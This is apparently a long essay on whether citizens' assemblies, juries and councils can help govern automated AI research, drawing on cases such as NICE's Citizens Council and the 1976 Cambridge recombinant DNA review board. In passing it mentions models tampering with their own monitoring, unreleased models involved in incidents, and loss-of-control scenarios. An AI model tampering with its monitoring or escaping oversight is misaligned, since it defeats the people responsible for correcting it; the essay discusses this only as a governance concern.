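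The sortition blog Equality by Lot objected in 2022 that elites would still dictate the jury's rules, agenda and information. Bagg replied in the comments that the narrow task protects the jurors' independence, and that his model also allows for bodies with wider powers, such as one that audits a whole agency over several months. His paper would have jurors get their information from openly partisan advocates on both sides, so nobody could hide an interest by pretending to be neutral.

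Having advocates argue opposing sides works in a courtroom because both sides can usually get the evidence. In automated AI research, the lab has nearly all of it. An advocate with only public documents would be arguing against one with the agents' logs, and because the challenger has to prove the case, the lab would tend to win by default. Oversight juries would therefore need the power to compel documents to be much use here.

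Bagg mainly worries that an additional veto would obstruct reform and protect the status quo. With AI, a jury's veto slows the labs down if it applies to permission to automate, but speeds them up if it applies to a regulator's restrictions.

Bagg's argument also creates a problem for the other half of the limited role, setting values beforehand. "What risks should society accept?" is a very open-ended question, which by his reasoning leaves the organisers plenty of room to steer the answer. Xiyue gives assemblies this task because it is about values, while Bagg would want to know how narrow it is. They could perhaps agree on having citizens judge concrete proposals that others have written, which is roughly how Bagg interprets the Irish citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion.

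### A council to choose AI constitutions

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, makes a proposal of this kind in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Tech Policy Press, June 2026). He suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve two-year terms. A constitution here is a document in which a lab sets out the values and rules that its models should follow.

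Members would select three constitutions rather than draft their own. Candidates would come from the labs, from nonprofit and university research groups, and from any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check that each candidate had the key components and posed no undue risks. The three winners would normally remain in place for two years, though the center could reconvene the council and suggest amendments if advances in AI's capabilities made them inadequate. Labs could decline to adopt any of the three, but they would then lose federal contracts that require one. Frazier expects few to refuse, and he thinks large private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

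Through the contracts, the proposal could affect companies without first passing a law to regulate them, which most plans for mini-publics can't do. Choosing from a list is also much easier than writing a constitution. But experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and three months is long enough for their choice of material to matter. Lobbyists could also target the same 100 people for two years, a problem that Bagg's short juries avoid.

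The council would also have little control over automated research. A constitution can forbid a model to tamper with its own monitoring, but it does not normally specify how much of the research the model should do. Frazier's standard applies to models that the government buys, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that labs use new models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed.

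### An attempt to keep values and science apart

All these proposals assume that someone can separate questions of value from questions of fact. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for, made the same assumption when it set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on social values. NICE considered itself well qualified to make scientific judgements but thought it had no special right to impose its own social values on patients.

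NICE asked 26 members of its Citizens Council whether it should take the severity of a disease into account (*Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness*, 2008). NICE measures the benefit of a treatment in QALYs, where one QALY is a year of perfect health or two years at half that quality. At the time, it normally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and rejected those above £30,000. Members could recommend building severity into the QALY calculation or leaving NICE's committees to consider it separately.

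NICE asked citizens a question about values, whether to take severity into account, and they also found a fault in how it measured quality of life. A member immediately asked what "severity" meant, and NICE had no agreed definition. Members then filled in the questionnaire that NICE used to score quality of life. One of them, a cheerful wheelchair user, got a negative score, which implied that she would be better off dead. By the end, members had voted 24 to 2 for taking severity into account, and all 24 wanted it kept out of the formula. They also called the questionnaire too blunt and asked for a thorough review of it and of the QALY.

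The council was influential for a while. *NICE and Fair?* describes how the council's advice helped shape the principles on social values that NICE issued in 2005. But citizens did not always produce the clear statement of values that the limited role requires. *Reframing citizen deliberation*, a chapter from an evaluation of the council's first four meetings, concludes that anyone looking in the council's reports for a reasoned account of ordinary people's values would be disappointed.

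The principles also lost influence over time. Council members had asked for flexibility in 2008, but *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* finds that NICE gave its committees increasingly specific rules in the following years, raising doubts about whether its methods still matched its stated principles. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* reports no evidence that the council has met since 2015. This supports Xiyue's pairing of setting values with reviewing conduct, since a citizens' body responsible for reviewing NICE's conduct might have challenged the move away from flexibility.

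### How much loss of human understanding is acceptable?

The severity question is harder for automated AI research. As AI does more of the work, the people responsible may understand less of it, and an assembly might have to say how much loss of understanding is acceptable.

Part of this is factual, because someone has to find out how much understanding people have lost and what harm follows. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of lost understanding in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments that human reviewers made per line of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet the share of those other changes that got a human review stayed at about 80%. This suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, though cleaner code would have a similar effect. Attention to code may have fallen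 further at the labs. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

Whether the loss is dangerous is also a factual question, and citizens have no advantage over experts in settling it. Chan and colleagues write that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors, but also that AI systems leave detailed logs and that automating routine work could free people to check more.

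A value judgement remains after experts have established the facts. Suppose they could show that a certain loss of understanding would bring new medicines a year sooner and add one percentage point to the chance of a serious undetected flaw. Their training would not equip them to judge whether that is a worthwhile trade-off, or whether it is fair to people who would bear the risk and get little of the benefit. Because people differ over how much research speed to give up for oversight, Chan and colleagues track whether the need for oversight is rising or falling and deliberately leave open how much is enough.

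The word "understanding" is hard to fit into the division. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts question a research team at short notice, and the team can't have AI answer for it. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work. To pass, the team needs somebody with a deep grasp of each important part of the design, the code and the research process. Good familiarity is enough for results and their analysis. The team doesn't have to explain a model's behavior any better than the industry in general can.

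These rules are sensible, but each involves a decision about which kinds of ignorance to tolerate. They require only one knowledgeable person per topic, and if she resigns, her colleagues on an important system have about two months to catch up. The last requirement would become easier to meet if the whole industry came to understand its models less well. An assembly that asked only for "adequate human understanding" would leave these decisions to whoever wrote the audit rules.

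Deciding how many audits to run involves the same mixture. If a fraction *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance, but if one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. This calculation is purely mathematical, but whether a 5% failure rate is worth 90 audits depends on how bad a failure would be, which is partly a disputed forecast and partly a matter of what people care about.

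Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that values belong inside scientific work wherever a mistake would have consequences outside it. An auditor faces this problem with every borderline team. If wrongly letting a project continue is *k* times as bad as wrongly halting it, the auditor should halt it whenever the probability that nobody understands it is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if wrongly letting the project continue is nine times as bad. An auditor who puts the probability at 20% would therefore let the project continue in the first case and halt it in the second, on the same evidence.

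It would help if experts reported the 20% and let others choose the threshold, and an assembly could sensibly debate the value of *k*. But the auditors have to decide which hesitant answers count as ignorance before they have any probability to report. *Inductive Risk* discusses a narrower reading of the argument, in which it threatens value-free science mainly in policy advice, where experts may be unable to withhold judgement. Advice on whether a lab may keep automating its research falls into this category.

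So after stating their values, citizens would still need to see the draft audit rules, try them on real examples and send them back if they measured the wrong thing, as the NICE council did with its questionnaire. Otherwise the auditors would settle much of the value question themselves, and citizens who later reviewed the lab's conduct would judge it by a standard that no citizen had chosen.

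## The case against relying on citizen deliberation

Sending draft audit rules back and forth between citizens and experts takes months and uses up scarce specialists' time. Practical sceptics think automated AI research is too technical, fast, secret and international for citizen deliberation to be worthwhile, and that the effort should go to regulators, auditors and treaties instead. Democratic sceptics think a small group chosen by lot has no right to decide for everyone else, even if it would decide well. Better briefings or a quicker timetable might persuade practical sceptics, but would not address the democratic objection.

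### A job for governments and auditors

The practical objection is that citizen deliberation could not keep up with the kind of research the labs are aiming for. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes a near future in which hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research and people read AI-written reports about it. In this scenario, according to the reports, the agents do two years' work in two weeks. At that rate, during a year-long assembly they would do research that would have taken 52 years at the old pace. The assembly's members would also be learning the subject from experts who no longer fully understood it.

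Secrecy could also limit what a citizen panel sees. Anthropic showed METR evidence it withheld from the public, and a lab would be reluctant to show such material to a large citizen panel. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is about 5% for a team of five auditors and 63% for a panel of 100.

A national assembly also has little influence abroad. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but adds that this requires the support of the United States and China. A British assembly could persuade its own government without affecting AI research in either country.

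GovAI's September paper on the intelligence explosion, for example, sets out a programme for the people who do have power. More than 20 researchers wrote it in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. They want policymakers to act early because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

Under the proposed programme, companies would report to governments how much of their research they had automated, how fast their models were improving, how they divided their research spending, and whether AI systems took part in high-stakes research decisions. Governments would also develop ways to steer the process, for example by requiring labs to run automated research on isolated networks, sharing incident reports internationally, and building the tools to verify an agreement on pace before anyone needs one. The last part of the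 programme is to prepare for the effects on society, including by making emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control.

In this last part, the authors want citizens, civil society and branches of government to have the means to "detect, document, and contest unlawful or harmful uses of AI". That would be a real power, similar to the review of conduct that supporters of a limited role favour. But people would use it after something had gone wrong, and it would give them no say in choosing a speed limit. The authors' position is still compatible with citizens' assemblies, since a minister could adopt their whole programme and ask an assembly for advice on parts of it.

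Other proposals have the same audience. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lab employees ask Washington for tools to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) followed with 23 recommendations. A strategy from RAND, an American research institute, also treats citizens mainly as people to inform and equip. It includes investing in the capacity of "citizens, firms, and governments to respond", which according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, means things like raising AI literacy and giving decision-makers better information.

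The argument that citizen deliberation is too slow is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to the alternatives. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, thinks lawmakers can't keep up either, and a law that takes 18 months to pass is slower than most citizens' assemblies. Preparing in advance is sensible, as the GovAI paper recommends, but citizens can discuss in advance any rule that officials can write in advance. There may also be more time than the worst case allows. Olson (2026), who covered the paper for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that the paper considers an intelligence explosion far from certain, since limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent one.

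The practical programme also does not settle when to use the ability to slow down, which the lab employees asked for. Auditors can measure how fast capabilities are growing, but somebody would still have to decide how fast is too fast. So the practical objection is a persuasive reason not to ask a panel to diagnose an incident or manage an emergency, which Xiyue would leave to specialists and officials anyway. It is a weaker reason not to ask a panel what the standards should be. The remaining objection is that the experts who would spend several weekends briefing a panel are often the same people a government needs to write its audit rules, and a small AI agency may not be able to spare them.

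### Blind deference

The best-known democratic objection comes from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that asking the wider public to accept a mini-public's verdict is asking for "blind deference", because the wider public takes no part in the mini-public's discussions.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) says that a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the other party's decision to match the one she would make herself, had she thought about it with the relevant information. Lafont's example is a voter who picks representatives by tossing a coin. Ignorance of the subject doesn't make deference blind. A person who knows nothing about AI but follows a trade union whose aims she shares has a good reason to expect a match. She may have no such reason if she defers to a brilliant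 committee because it is likely to be right, since its decisions could go against everything she values.

Lafont objects to relying on a committee even if it is likely to be right, because politics differs from science. Scientists can ignore a view that somebody refuted long ago, but a law coerces people who have an equal right to shape it, so its supporters owe them reasons they could come to accept. People also can't make a conclusion their own without knowing the reasons for it. She gives the example of a majority that favours allowing gene editing of human embryos. It might think the practice is harmless or that the benefits outweigh serious risks, and these reasons have different implications for other policies.

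The same is true of automated AI research. An assembly might vote to slow it down because members distrust the labs, want to protect jobs, or fear losing control of AI. A citizen who heard only the verdict could not tell whether a lab that passed a strict audit should be allowed to speed up again.

Supporters of mini-publics reply that the panel mirrors the population, so its informed view is probably the one the public would hold if it were equally informed. Lafont points out that the panel also mirrors the population's disagreements. Unless the panel is unanimous, she argues, people outside it have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does.

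This goes too far. If a representative panel votes 70 to 30, a citizen with no idea how she would have voted on it has roughly a 70% chance of having sided with the majority. Lafont concedes something similar in her reply to the political philosopher Robert Goodin, where she agrees that following a majority isn't blind if a person does so because, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants most often. But a citizen who knows that her values are unusual can't assume the 70% applies to her, and after a vote of 52 to 48 even a typical citizen would have little idea which side she would have taken. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest for citizens with unusual values and for close votes.

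Lafont's argument doesn't help practical sceptics either, because she also criticises "expertocratic shortcuts", in which the public defers to experts. Anyone who accepts her argument can't simply hand automated AI research to auditors. Elected politicians would have to defend the auditors' powers and standards in public, and other people would need a way to challenge them.

### Who can remove the members?

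Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended this criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). Lottocracy is rule by people chosen by lot. They mainly object that voters can remove a representative who ignores them but cannot remove someone chosen by lot, who made no promises, represents no party and will never stand for re-election.

Lafont and Urbinati argue that an equal chance of selection does not make up for this. As Pénigaud de Mourgues explains in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review of their book, they think a lottery equalises only the chance to exercise "unilateral power over others". The chance is also tiny. Frazier's proposed council would draw 100 Americans every two years from about 270 million adults, so a person would have roughly a one in 90,000 chance of serving over 60 years of adult life.

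Relying on a citizen panel would cause trouble when the panel and the public disagreed, and good deliberation makes that more likely. Suppose 40% of the public supports a pause in automated AI research. A representative panel also starts at 40%, but rises to 65% after hearing the evidence, while the public, which has not heard it, stays at 40%. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, ask who should prevail in such a conflict between elected and randomly chosen bodies. The assembly is merely advisory if the elected body prevails, but otherwise a few people overrule everyone else's representatives.

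Vandamme, in *Citizens' assemblies and accountability*, replies that people can be accountable without facing punishment. An assembly could publish its reasons and answer questions from the press. If it were powerful, the public could also hold a recall vote on whether to dissolve it. But members who have to defend themselves in public are easier to pressure, and shy people may refuse to serve. About 40% of Americans say they fear speaking in front of an audience. A threat of dismissal would also weaken the independence that Bagg considers the main advantage of choosing people by lot.

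Landemore replies that accountability is a matter of good governance and is not what makes a system democratic. Elections don't provide it especially well either, since voters sometimes punish governments for droughts. Vandamme accepts that electoral accountability is poor but doesn't think it is useless. He also wants the organisers to be accountable, since they often make the key design choices and they present a panel as speaking for the public.

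For automated AI research, whether an assembly would reduce voters' control depends on whose decisions it took over. Taking decisions from Congress would reduce that control, but taking them from OpenAI would not, because voters did not choose the heads of the labs and can't remove them. Lafont and Urbinati could still fairly ask why Congress shouldn't take over those decisions instead.

### Advice, trust and referendums

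Most assemblies only give advice, which seems to answer the objection. Vandamme agrees that accountability matters less when elected politicians make the final decision. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique* (2024) makes a similar point about a chamber chosen by lot and checked by an elected one, since the public could examine a bill before the elected chamber voted on it.

Lafont and Urbinati object that advice sent straight from a panel to officials still bypasses everyone else. They think the public largely ignored the European Union's citizens' panels because the panels gave it nothing to do. They suggest that civil society groups collect signatures for proposals, which assemblies would then review, improve and rank. A parliament would have to debate the results, or the public would vote on them. A petition to require permission for unsupervised AI research could take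 this route. Pénigaud de Mourgues remarks that such a scheme gives the assembly considerable power, which makes the scheme itself rather lottocratic.

Another defence is trust by proxy, which the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012. Nobody has time to study every issue, so people without a view could follow a mini-public's recommendation when they vote. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but wins 80% because people with no opinion follow the panel. Opponents would face what looked like overwhelming support, though the added votes came from people who had never considered the question.

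Voters who follow a party also borrow its judgement, but they usually know roughly what it stands for. A panel could give them similar help by publishing how members with different values voted and why. A worker worried about her job could then see what members with the same worry concluded. Goodin (2020) argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that there are many reasonable ways to take other people's judgement into account between the two extremes in his title. A survey that Lafont discusses provides some evidence that the public thinks about panels this way. People accepted an assembly's decision more readily if they saw its members as like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for whether they liked the decision. They also wanted the opposing camp to have seats.

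A referendum after the assembly, which Landemore's third tier would ideally include, is the most complete answer to the democratic sceptics, because everyone bound by the result can vote on it. But it adds months to a process that may already be too slow, which strengthens the practical sceptics' objection.

### Borrowed legitimacy

Some critics argue that a consultation can be worse than none. Suppose a government has already agreed to let a lab's agents run research without close supervision, and then convenes a panel to ask what safeguards people would like. The members give sensible answers, and the minister announces that citizens helped shape the policy. Even though nobody lied to the panel or interfered with its vote, opponents of the agreement now seem to be arguing against the public. Without the panel, the government would have had to defend the decision on its merits.

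The argument assumes that the panel can't reject the agreement and that the public mistakes advice on the details for consent to the whole. A panel that could say no might instead embarrass the minister, who would then have to explain why the agreement should go ahead anyway.

How far to rely on citizens therefore depends partly on questions of fact. These are whether lay people can judge hazardous research or only the values at stake in it, whether they reach their own conclusions or ones determined by the experts' framing, whether conveners control the result, whether anyone acts on it, and whether citizens can finish in time. Landemore and Tang need favourable answers to all of these. Supporters of a limited role can accept that lay people judge technical matters badly, as long as they judge values well and somebody listens. Practical sceptics expect lay judgement and timing to be the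 weak points, but evidence could change their minds. Lafont's objection would apply even if every answer were favourable, because the panel would still be deciding for people who had taken no part in its discussions.

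## Whether lay people can judge hazardous research

Supporters of citizen deliberation often say that ordinary people have shown they can handle technical subjects. This can mean that people learned facts, gave sensible reasons for their recommendations, or reached a good decision. A quiz before and after can show learning, and transcripts and written reports can show reasoning. It is much harder to show that a decision was good, because someone has to know what the right decision was, and a panel that learned the facts and argued carefully could still be wrong.

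### Cambridge halts gene splicing

The closest precedent for a lay panel on automated AI research comes from a dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. Molecular biologists were among the first to worry about it, and in 1974 they called for a halt to certain experiments that might create new diseases. In 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to draft safety rules. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. Park and Thacher (1977) pointed out in *Dealing With Experts* that most members of the panel that wrote the guidelines were already using the technique or planned to.

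When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two days of public hearings. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast history, plays recordings of them. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had a long-running feud with Harvard, demanded an absolute guarantee of zero risk, which no honest scientist could give. Councillor David Clem, more usefully, decided that he was not competent to evaluate the scientific risk and looked instead at how the scientists had arrived at their safety rules. He objected that people with a stake in an activity should not also regulate it. That objection requires no knowledge of biology, and critics now make it about AI labs that set their own risk thresholds.

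Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments and a review board to study the hazards. The council later extended the halt.

### Nine residents and a narrow question

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan (1976) wrote to the council that he had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

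He appointed nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a policy programme at Tufts University
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a former councillor who had chaired the council's health committee
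- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor

The health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and Hayes became chairman of the eight who remained. (Some later accounts say seven.)

None of the board's nine members had done biological research, but five had some connection with health care or health policy, and two had sat on the city council. The board is therefore better evidence of what capable, well-connected residents can do than of what a randomly selected panel would do.

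Sullivan asked the board whether P3 experiments might harm public health in the city. Members could hire scientific advisers with his approval and ask Harvard and MIT for safety reports and laboratory plans. They met twice a week for more than four months. Park and Thacher count 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, eminent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and radical critics. Testimony and deliberation together took more than 100 hours. By comparison, a citizens' assembly that meets for four weekends has perhaps 60 hours in total.

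### The verdict and the law

In December 1976 the board reported its unanimous view that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. One member compared the process to a trial in which the jurors wear one another out, so the unanimity may overstate how far they agreed. Two months later the council turned the recommendations into law by 9 votes to 0, with Vellucci voting in favour.

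The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the federal rules in several ways:

- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to a standard called EK2, which rarely survive outside a laboratory.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all their laboratory staff, and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
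- They had to make a good-faith effort to detect escaped organisms in their workers' bodies, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee needed at least one community member from outside, whom a city health board would approve.
- A new city committee would review every proposed experiment and visit the laboratories.

Experiments that the NIH thought needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2 remained forbidden. A violation could cost $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory. The ordinance also covered privately funded work, whereas the federal guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research.

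The EK2 rule is probably the best evidence of how the board reasoned. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the combination of P3 and EK2 would be safe enough even for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites required it. In *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes told Dalton that members expected the authorities might downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and that weakened bacteria would add protection without much trouble for researchers. They had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. The ordinance addressed the same worry by requiring the city committee to approve any experiment that the NIH later moved to a lower level. The members did not have to outthink the biologists to see that a safety classification could loosen over time and to borrow a precaution against it.

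Krimsky wrote afterwards that the board had noticed how many assurances of safety rested on analogy and evolutionary theory, with little data behind them. His praise for his own board counts for less than praise from outsiders. But Meselson was also impressed, and so was George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, even though the decision had just gone against him.

### Was it a good decision?

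In hindsight, a ban would have been a mistake. Recombinant DNA led to better insulin and new vaccines, and fifty years after the hearings, Cambridge Day reported no known public health crisis linked to the technique anywhere. The board's extra rules were probably stricter than necessary. Scientists later tried some of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory, with reassuring results, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard turned its planned laboratory into offices. Hayes had been right that the authorities would downgrade experiments, but they had good reason to do so.

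The good outcome doesn't prove that the board was right to let the research go ahead. If the work had carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious outbreak, allowing it would have been reckless but would still have ended well 99 times out of 100. It is more telling that any mistakes the board made did little harm. By 1983 most scientists acknowledged that the restrictions had had little effect on them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Just a Little Nervous*.

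The arrangements also lasted. In 1980 the council brought the board back to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The next year the council voted 8 to 1 to extend the rules to private companies and made them share the cost of enforcement (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the local industry, describes the company's president taking samples from nearby sewers and answering pointed questions from city officials, attention that few national AI regulators could expect from a chief executive.

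The rules also didn't drive companies away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the ordinance the most restrictive in the United States and credit it with creating an unexpectedly business-friendly environment. The likely reason, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, is that clear rules made it safer for lenders and developers to invest in laboratories. About 130 biotech companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Harvard and MIT would presumably have attracted many of them under any reasonable rules, but the strict rules were at least not a major obstacle.

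### How far the precedent applies to AI

Much of the Cambridge dispute resembles the current debate about automating AI research. The hazard was hypothetical, eminent experts disagreed about it, the researchers had largely written their own rules, and some of them stood to make a lot of money. Park and Thacher thought the board could stand up to Harvard partly because local scientists and technicians were available to contradict Harvard's witnesses. AI has such critics too, including many of the lab employees who have called for a slowdown.

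The differences mostly made the board's job easier than an AI panel's would be. The danger was physical and local. It would have escaped from a particular building, through a drain or in a laboratory worker's gut, and the city could inspect and close that building. Only two universities were involved. Cambridge could also wait half a year without fearing that a rival power would get ahead. The wait did not delay Harvard, whose new laboratory was not due to be ready until May or June 1977. MIT's laboratories had been ready since late December, so it lost a few weeks. A six-month halt at a frontier lab would be far more expensive, and companies and governments would fight it much harder.

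The board also had an easier question, because the NIH had already sorted experiments by hazard and members only had to decide whether one category was safe enough under a known set of rules. Park and Thacher complained that this left out who would benefit from genetic engineering and what people would use it for, and the board acknowledged in its report that such issues went beyond its charge. The question of how fast to automate AI research resembles those issues much more than the question the board answered. The case is therefore better evidence for asking citizens whether a lab may run a certain kind of experiment under certain safeguards than for asking them to set the pace of a whole field.

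### What 74 people learned about human enhancement

Nobody seems to have tested what the Cambridge board's members learned. Three decades later, in March 2008, university researchers ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum on "human enhancement", the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve people's abilities, such as with bionic eyes. They measured participants' learning and opinions in detail, but the forum had no decision to make. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe the process in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*. Seventy-four people at six sites across the United States read a 61-page briefing and met locally for a weekend. Over the following weeks they joined nine two-hour online sessions with the other sites, and experts answered their questions in some of these. They then met locally for a second weekend, and each site wrote a report that all its members could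 accept.

Participants answered an average of 4 of 6 factual questions correctly before the forum and 5.3 after it. They also became surer of what they knew. On a scale from −6 to 12 that gave more credit for correct answers people were certain of than for correct guesses, the average score rose from 3.7 to 9.0. But six questions are very few for such a wide subject, and participants could already answer most of them. Judging which of two disagreeing experts is right also takes much more than knowing these answers.

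Opinions about the risks and benefits moved a good deal.

| View of the technologies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |

The number of people who thought the risks were greater and the number who thought the benefits were greater both grew, because almost everyone formed an opinion. As a share of people with an opinion, the first group rose from 13% to 29%, while the second fell from 51% to 47%. Participants also became more worried, though 98% called themselves hopeful both before and after. On average, they wanted less government spending on enhancement research than at the start, and they ended up opposing four of the five enhancements the organisers asked about. The exception was implants that detect diseases early.

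Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Before the forum, 55% had no opinion on whether the benefits of the technologies exceeded the risks, yet 82% were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancing human capabilities would exceed the risks. The questions were worded differently, but people with settled views would not have given such different answers. By the end, more participants wanted the government to guarantee access to enhancements that average Americans couldn't afford (63%, up from 57%), and more thought that individuals, not insurers, should pay for enhancements (32%, up from 14%). A person could hold both views, for instance by wanting help only for the poor, but the percentages don't show whether participants had reconciled them.

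The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on learning. About 81% of participants said they endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, and only 3% objected to many. Hamlett and colleagues take these answers as a strong sign that people had not simply gone along with the majority. That is reasonable, but people can sincerely endorse a bad argument. A better test would have been for outsiders who did not know the participants to score the reasons in the six reports.

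The forum put the same question to six panels. All six worried about whether regulation would be effective, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement. Only three raised military uses, and only three raised damage to the environment. Because all the panels read the same briefing and met online throughout, their agreement is less impressive than it looks, and their disagreement about which dangers to include is harder to dismiss. A government that had convened only one panel might never have heard about military uses.

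The participants also did not mirror the public. The organisers recruited them through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid them $500 each. Among participants, 41% were liberal and 14% conservative, compared with 25% and 36% of Americans, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of Americans. People used to studying would probably learn more from a 61-page briefing than a random sample would. The number of participants is also uncertain. The Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* quotes a brochure from the organisers that gives the number as 86. If a dozen people dropped out, the results describe only those who stayed.

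No one can say whether the six panels reached good conclusions, because most of the enhancements did not exist and no official had promised to act on the reports. The participants seem to have noticed the lack of official commitment, since they left feeling more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect what happened.

### Juries and panels on AI

Apart from consultations run by AI companies, deliberations on AI have tended to cover how people use it rather than how labs develop it. Two British citizens' juries from 2019 are probably the most relevant to automated research. Each had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers described three AI systems, ranging from a less accurate one that could explain its decisions to a very accurate one that could not. Jurors chose between them in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys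 to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases but valued explanations at least as much in the other two. The jurors said accuracy mattered most where a wrong answer could do serious harm, while explanations would help a rejected job applicant do better next time and help people spot bias. This is good evidence of reasoning, because the jurors considered the circumstances of each case instead of giving the same answer to all of them. It can't show that they chose correctly, since how much accuracy to give up for an explanation is partly a matter of values.

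Other panels have considered broader questions. In November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, Connected by Data had 11 members of the public follow public events about AI, and the group called for citizens to have a part in governing it. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote messages for European policymakers. These panels show that lay people can discuss AI and agree on general principles, but neither had to decide how far labs should automate their own research, and general principles would not have settled that question.

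The British jurors' task was closer to that of a panel on automated AI research, because they had to weigh human understanding against better results. But the organisers gave the jurors accuracy figures for each system, which they could take as given. The panel would have no such figures, because experts disagree about the benefits and dangers of automating AI research.

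## How experts and briefing material shape the result

If the organisers had given different accuracy figures to the British jurors who compared AI systems, the jurors might have reasoned equally well and chosen differently. A panel on automated AI research would depend even more on its organisers, because most members would have little knowledge of their own with which to judge the documents and witnesses chosen for them.

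### Where framing enters

Organisers begin to shape the result when they choose the question and the options. In 1999 a jury of 14 residents advised Edinburgh's council on how to reduce air pollution. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) reports that the witnesses gave evidence on the five measures in the council's strategy. A juror who preferred a sixth measure would probably have had to argue for it alone. Members of an AI panel would have the same problem if they wanted public ownership of the labs but had heard evidence only about audits and limits on the speed of research.

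A briefing can be accurate throughout and still favour one answer. Its first page might cite the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research from 1% to 26%. Or it might cite Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration, and the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff could not use. Both versions would be accurate, but readers of the first would probably worry more about speed.

The time each witness gets also matters. At a climate summit in London in 2007, 152 members of the public heard a government speaker for 20 minutes, and speakers for business, trade unions, consumers and academia for five minutes each. Nobody presented an opposing argument.

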